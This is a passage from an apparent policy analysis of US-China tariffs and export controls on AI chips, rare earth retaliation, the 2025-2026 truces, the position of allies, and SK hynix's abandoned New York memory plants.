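| Memory chips | South Korean chips, after some delay | No, and the European Community objected | Fast | Yes |
| Screens | Laptops assembled abroad | No | Fast | Yes |
| Soviet computers | Copies and slower Western machines | Yes, with exceptions | Fast | No |
| Satellites | European and Israeli satellites | No | Slower | No |
| Rare earths | More efficient designs | No | Slow | No |

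Both import cases hurt the American companies that bought the protected good. The 1987 tariffs did less harm because they fell mainly on finished products that buyers could get from other suppliers. This fits the theory of effective protection, and suggests that if Washington wants to use tariffs to pressure a foreign government, it should not put them on chips that American data centres need.

Export controls on satellites failed to keep them from China because other countries sold them. CoCom's export controls had wider support, and the Soviet Union fell further behind. Rapid technological change helped CoCom because Soviet copies were soon out of date, but it hurt the price floors for memory chips because officials could not keep up with falling costs. Rapid change therefore favours export controls on AI chips, as long as China cannot get the newest chips elsewhere.

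Five cases are too few to prove any of this. Four yes-or-no characteristics can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. CoCom is the only case with broad allied support, but it is also the only one aimed at a centrally planned economy, and either could explain the result. Historians also tend to study dramatic disputes rather than tariffs that brought in a factory without controversy or licence refusals that drew little attention.

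Both import cases targeted Japan, an American ally that relied on the United States for its defence and so had a strong reason to settle in 1986 and comply in 1987. China has no such reason, and it can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

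## Retaliation, bargaining and the response of allies

China restricted rare earth exports twice in 2025, first after American tariffs and then after an American export rule. Both times, Washington made concessions to end the dispute. The table lists the main measures since April 2025 and the evidence that each one provoked a response from the other side.

| Measure | Answer | Evidence of a link |
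|---|---|---|
| US tariffs on nearly all trading partners, 2 April 2025 | China requires export licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Strong, since the answer came within days |
| US guidance on Huawei's AI chips, mid-May 2025 | China stops rare earth exports | Timing only |
| China's rare earth stop, May 2025 | US restricts exports of chip design software and ethane | Strong, since ethane has no clear security use |
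| US rule on affiliates of listed companies, 29 September 2025 | China's wider rare earth rules, 9 October 2025 | Strong on timing, though China must have drafted the rules earlier |
| Pentagon expands its blacklist of Chinese companies, 2026 | China bars dual-use exports to ten US companies, 22 June 2026 | China gave this reason |
| US telecom regulator restricts Chinese companies, 2026 | China tightens export controls on drones, 5 August 2026 | China gave this reason |
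| US chip rule, 16 November 2026 | China threatens countermeasures, 17 November 2026 | China gave this reason |
| Proposed US tariffs on 14 economies, 25 November 2026 | China rejects the findings | Direct reply, but no new measure |

### From tariffs to a looser chip control

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes China's April 2025 rare earth licences as a reaction to Trump's tariffs. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, presents them as retaliation for American chip controls. The timing suggests that the tariffs were the trigger, because the chip controls were already more than two years old. But China had built its licensing system well before April. In 2020 it passed an export control law modelled on the American one, and from 2023 it required licences for other materials, including gallium, germanium and graphite. The tariffs probably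 determined when China restricted rare earths, while the earlier chip controls help explain why it was prepared to do so.

The licences slowed shipments, and in mid-May China halted them to all countries, which threatened factories in Europe as well as the United States. Washington then restricted exports of chip design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

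In June both governments backed down. China agreed to issue rare earth licences. The United States lifted its new restrictions, agreed to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and at least implicitly promised not to add more export controls. A dispute that began with tariffs therefore ended with the United States loosening a chip control. The administration may have wanted to allow H20 sales anyway, since Nvidia was lobbying for them, but the tariffs gave China an opportunity to ask for them.

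### The affiliates rule and the October truce

The Entity List originally applied only to the companies named on it, so a listed company could buy American technology through a subsidiary. The affiliates rule of September 2025 closed this gap by covering subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. China responded ten days later with a rule that copied the American approach and covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. A Japanese company selling a motor to an American customer might therefore need China's permission if the magnets contained Chinese dysprosium.

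Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea at the end of October. The Kuala Lumpur Joint Arrangement, which Newsroom America dates to 30 October 2025, contains the accompanying tariff rate. The United States lowered its tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule. China promised to act against fentanyl ingredients and to buy American soybeans again. It also suspended for one year its October rules on foreign-made goods and on subsidiaries.

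CSIS does not list the April licensing requirement among the measures China suspended. This may help explain why Chinese rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### Measures and summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The results of the first two meetings included a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026) reports that the September meeting also began a dialogue on AI but left the technology competition unresolved.

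Between the summits, China answered American restrictions with limited ones of its own. In June it barred ten American companies from receiving dual-use goods, including MP Materials, which runs the only active rare earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) calls the measure largely symbolic. China still chose its targets shrewdly, because both companies are meant to reduce American dependence on China. If they need Chinese equipment or materials, the ban could prolong that dependence, much as American controls on chipmaking machines prolong China's.

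China's commerce ministry called the August measures "overall restrained" and threatened more if the United States added new restrictions, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

Neither of the November measures seems to have been a response to anything China had done. The chip rule against renting compute abroad came after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. The Straits Times reports that Trump often makes threats about technology before meeting Xi, so the rule may also have been meant to pressure Xi.

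The new tariff proposals mostly replace tariffs the Supreme Court struck down. The investigation behind them opened on 11 March, less than three weeks after the ruling, and the proposed 20% rate for most Chinese goods matches the rate in the Kuala Lumpur arrangement. Washington was therefore trying to restore tariffs it had already bargained over. China nevertheless called overcapacity "a false issue" (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). Chinese experts warned in interviews that the plan could undo earlier agreements (Yin and Chu, 2026, *US tariff plan targeting China, other economies risks offsetting trade negotiation gains*).

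China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted with the chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But Xi met Trump on the day the rule took effect, and the two planned to meet again in Miami in December.

China has retaliated against both tariffs and targeted restrictions, so a government cannot avoid retaliation by choosing tariffs. The most severe exchange followed the tariffs of April 2025, but those were far larger than any Washington is now proposing, so they are a poor guide to how China would respond to a modest tariff.

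### What tariffs have won

The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, defends tariffs by arguing that diplomacy without them has failed. He says leaders including Joe Biden and Xi have recognised the threat from excess capacity since 2016, but that years of declarations at the G7, the G20 and the World Trade Organization brought no meaningful change (China Money Network, *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners*, 2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the Board of Trade, a joint body set up after the May summit, had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship".

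Bargaining with China has produced modest results. China will probably buy as many soybeans in 2026 as it promised, but it has made few of the other farm purchases it agreed to, according to AsiaOne. The pause in its rare earth rules is hardly a gain, because China had adopted those rules in response to an American measure. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that the United States had gained nothing strategically, while China had won an easing of the technology embargo. Analysts can judge only what the two governments announce, and any private understandings might be worth more than the public terms.

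China also has a reason to make its promised concessions slowly, because it can withhold the remaining ones if Washington becomes tougher. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that Beijing had learned to fulfil its promises step by step.

Tariffs have won larger promises from friendly economies, including the investments pledged by Japan and Taiwan. Under the November proposals, Vietnam, India and Singapore would likewise each get a lower rate for signing a trade agreement. These governments have more to lose than China, because many depend on the United States for defence as well as export sales. Tariffs therefore seem to give the United States more leverage over the countries whose help it needs in the race than over China.

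Tariffs do have one important advantage over chip controls in bargaining. Washington can lower a tariff as part of a deal without giving China any computing power, and American buyers save money, whereas relaxing a chip control gives up part of the US lead. A government looking for a concession to offer should therefore prefer tariff cuts.

The same advantage makes tariff threats harder to believe. American buyers pay most of a tariff, so carrying out the threat hurts them too. Federal courts have also cut down the tariff programme twice in 2026, as Almazora (2026) notes in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*. In April 2025 Trump could raise tariffs within days under emergency powers, whereas the excess-capacity investigation took eight and a half months just to produce a proposal. Washington can still lower tariffs quickly, but raising them quickly on a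 whole country's goods has been much harder since the Supreme Court's ruling.

### Trading away export controls

The argument for using export controls as leverage is that they threaten to deprive China of something it cannot easily replace. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the focus of trade tensions had moved from tariffs in 2025 to export controls, with the United States restricting chips and China restricting rare earths.

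Kennedy and three CSIS colleagues argue in *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* that Washington should not use export controls to bargain. If a government lifts a security control in return for an economic concession, other governments will doubt that the control was necessary and will be less willing to adopt the next one.

The truce also directly weakened US export controls. CSIS found that the United States had effectively paused all export control actions that might affect China. It had added an average of 50 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. At those rates, a one-year pause meant between 50 and 264 fewer listings, although many of the later additions concerned supplies to Russia. Listed companies could also keep buying through their subsidiaries.

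Restrictions that last only a few weeks may be the worst choice. When the United States restricted chip design software in 2025, China moved public funding to its own software companies and did not reverse this when Washington lifted the restriction. The restriction gave China a strong reason to replace American software but did not deny it that software for long enough to matter.

A control that Washington would never lift gives China no reason to make concessions, so the same control cannot work well both as a permanent barrier and as something to trade. The November 2026 chip rule already has this problem. Chinese developers must replace their rented compute before the February deadline if they believe the rule will last, but they can wait if they expect Trump to trade it away when the truce comes up for renewal in January.

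### Whether chip controls outlast rare earth controls

Camba expects chip controls to outlast China's rare earth controls, partly because other countries are already planning new refineries and magnet plants. China has about 70% of the world's refining capacity for strategic minerals, but projects in Australia, Canada, Norway and Japan could considerably weaken its position by the early 2030s. Restricting exports also disrupts China's own market. In August 2025, after an interruption in shipments, the Chinese price of a material used in magnets rose by about 40%, which raised costs for Chinese magnet makers.

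Two parts of this argument are weak. Camba concedes that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace, and these were among the first that China restricted. Camba also relies on an estimate that smuggled chips in 2024 amounted to only 6% to 10% of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI later estimated that they made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, so smuggling weakens American chip controls more than Camba assumed.

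CSIS is more pessimistic about both kinds of control, because each use gives the target another reason to find a substitute. This is consistent with Camba, since the two kinds can lose effectiveness at different speeds.

In a negotiation, however, the speed of the harm matters as much as how long it lasts. A factory uses up magnets with every motor it makes, but a data centre keeps its chips for years. Suppose both countries stop their exports for three months. A carmaker with one month's supply of magnets loses two months of production. An AI developer whose stock of chips would have doubled over the year can still use all its existing chips, and ends the three months with 16% less compute than it had planned.

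This probably explains why Washington gave way so quickly in 2025 even though its choke point may last longer. Larger stockpiles would reduce the pressure. Hyundai and Kia, for example, hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, so a three-month halt in supply would not close their factories. If the United States built similar reserves, it could get through a dispute without trading away its chip controls.

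### The countries in the middle

American controls on chipmaking machines work only if the Netherlands and Japan adopt them too, and controls on chips and memory require cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea. The United States has used pressure as well as persuasion to get its allies to cooperate. It claimed authority over some of ASML's machines because they contain American technology, and dropped the claim once the Dutch government had adopted similar controls.

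The older system, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary. It replaced the Cold War controls in 1996, and its member governments agree on a common list of dual-use goods. Changes take three years on average and need every member's consent, so Russia, which is a member, can block them. In 2024 the United States and its allies began to coordinate controls without Russia, and CSIS recommends building on this with smaller groups that can decide faster.

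Cooperating with American export controls is riskier for allies when Washington trades those controls away. Suppose the Dutch government stops ASML from repairing machines in China at Washington's request, and Washington later lets American toolmakers return to China in exchange for rare earths. ASML would lose customers to its American competitors because it had cooperated. Chatham House argues that sudden changes in American chip policy make planning difficult in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and that American allies should avoid relying too heavily on AI systems they do not control.

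Tariffs give allies a second grievance, since the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all face duties under the November proposals. But no ally appears to have publicly refused a chip control because of a tariff. The Netherlands and Japan also have their own security reasons for limiting China's access to advanced machines.

China can also punish American allies. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan. In the first two months, its shipments of the controlled products there fell by 43%, and shipments of rare earths fell by 78%. Japanese companies process Chinese rare earths for American weapons, cars and chips, so a lasting shortage would affect the United States too.

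### Whether tariffs push Southeast Asia towards China

Webster and Yin argued in their Atlantic Council article that American tariffs could lead Southeast Asian governments to work more closely with China, which would make it easier for Chinese companies to obtain restricted chips. After Trump announced the April 2025 tariffs, Xi visited Vietnam, Malaysia and Cambodia. China reached agreements on trade and investment, including a call for more AI cooperation with Malaysia.

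Their second piece of evidence is a jump in Taiwanese exports. Taiwan shipped $307 million of processors and related computer hardware to Malaysia in April 2025, more than half the total for all of 2024. That month, Taiwan's processor exports to Southeast Asia exceeded those to the United States for the first time on record. Webster and Yin accept that this does not prove the chips went on to China, since Malaysia was also building many data centres.

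The evidence that the tariffs pushed the region toward China is weak. Xi's tour of three countries would have taken more than two weeks to arrange, so he would probably have gone even without the tariffs, though they gave him a better argument to make there. Taiwan's processor exports reflect demand for hardware that is mostly American in design, so they don't show that the region was turning to Chinese technology.

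Export controls give Malaysian companies a more direct reason to look for a Chinese supplier than American tariffs do. Controls can delay or block the purchase of an Nvidia chip, while an American tariff does not raise the chip's price in Malaysia. In a CSIS survey from March 2026, 56% of chip and information technology companies reported average waits of more than 180 days for an American export licence, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays. So far Huawei makes too few AI chips to take much advantage of this.

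A better test would compare countries. If tariffs have this effect, Chinese companies should gain more of the market for data-centre equipment in Vietnam, where the proposed tariff is highest, than in Singapore, where it could be much lower. The export controls complicate even this comparison, because Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia came under the new chip licensing rule nine days before the tariff proposals.

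### Samsung, SK hynix and the New York plants

South Korea's memory makers are under pressure from both tariffs and targeted restrictions. On 4 December 2026, after the groundbreaking for TSMC's new plant in Arizona, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) describes the threat as renewed pressure on Samsung and SK hynix. A day earlier, the US government had published a finding that the South Korean memory industry was excessively concentrated. Two companies have more than 70% of the world market for DRAM and 51% of the market for NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and data centres.

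Those shares also limit the threat, because American buyers could not easily replace so much memory and would pay much of any tariff on it while they waited for new factories.

The same week, SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, dropped a plan to build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. It had intended to invest about $45 billion, which might eventually have grown to $100 billion. SK hynix wanted to expand its NAND factory in Dalian, China, and use the revenue to help pay for the American plants. The expansion required American chipmaking machines, which SK hynix needed licences to send to China. Solidigm had made the New York project conditional on Washington's approval, which had still not come when it withdrew, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

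The tariff threat was meant to make SK hynix build in the United States, but the export controls held up the money it planned to use. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment.

The licences were not the only cause. One of Reuters' sources said that the market slowdown had also contributed to the decision. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. The 35% tax credit for chip factories was also due to expire at the end of the year, as the county's executive noted in China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). If the whole $45 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth almost $16 billion. Even in a better market, a licence that arrived in January might therefore have come too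 late to save the project.

Washington had reason to hesitate because new machines in Dalian would increase chip production in China. But NAND constrains Chinese AI less than high-bandwidth memory does, and limiting SK hynix in Dalian leaves more of the market to its Chinese competitor, Yangtze Memory Technologies. Granting the licence in exchange for the New York plants would again have traded an export control for an economic benefit, though with an ally's company instead of with China.

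SK hynix is still building its $4 billion plant in Indiana, which will package high-bandwidth memory and is due to begin mass production in the second half of 2029. That plant matters more for AI than the New York ones would have. But it won't make the memory chips itself, so SK hynix would probably have to import them from South Korea, and a memory tariff without an exemption would raise the plant's costs.
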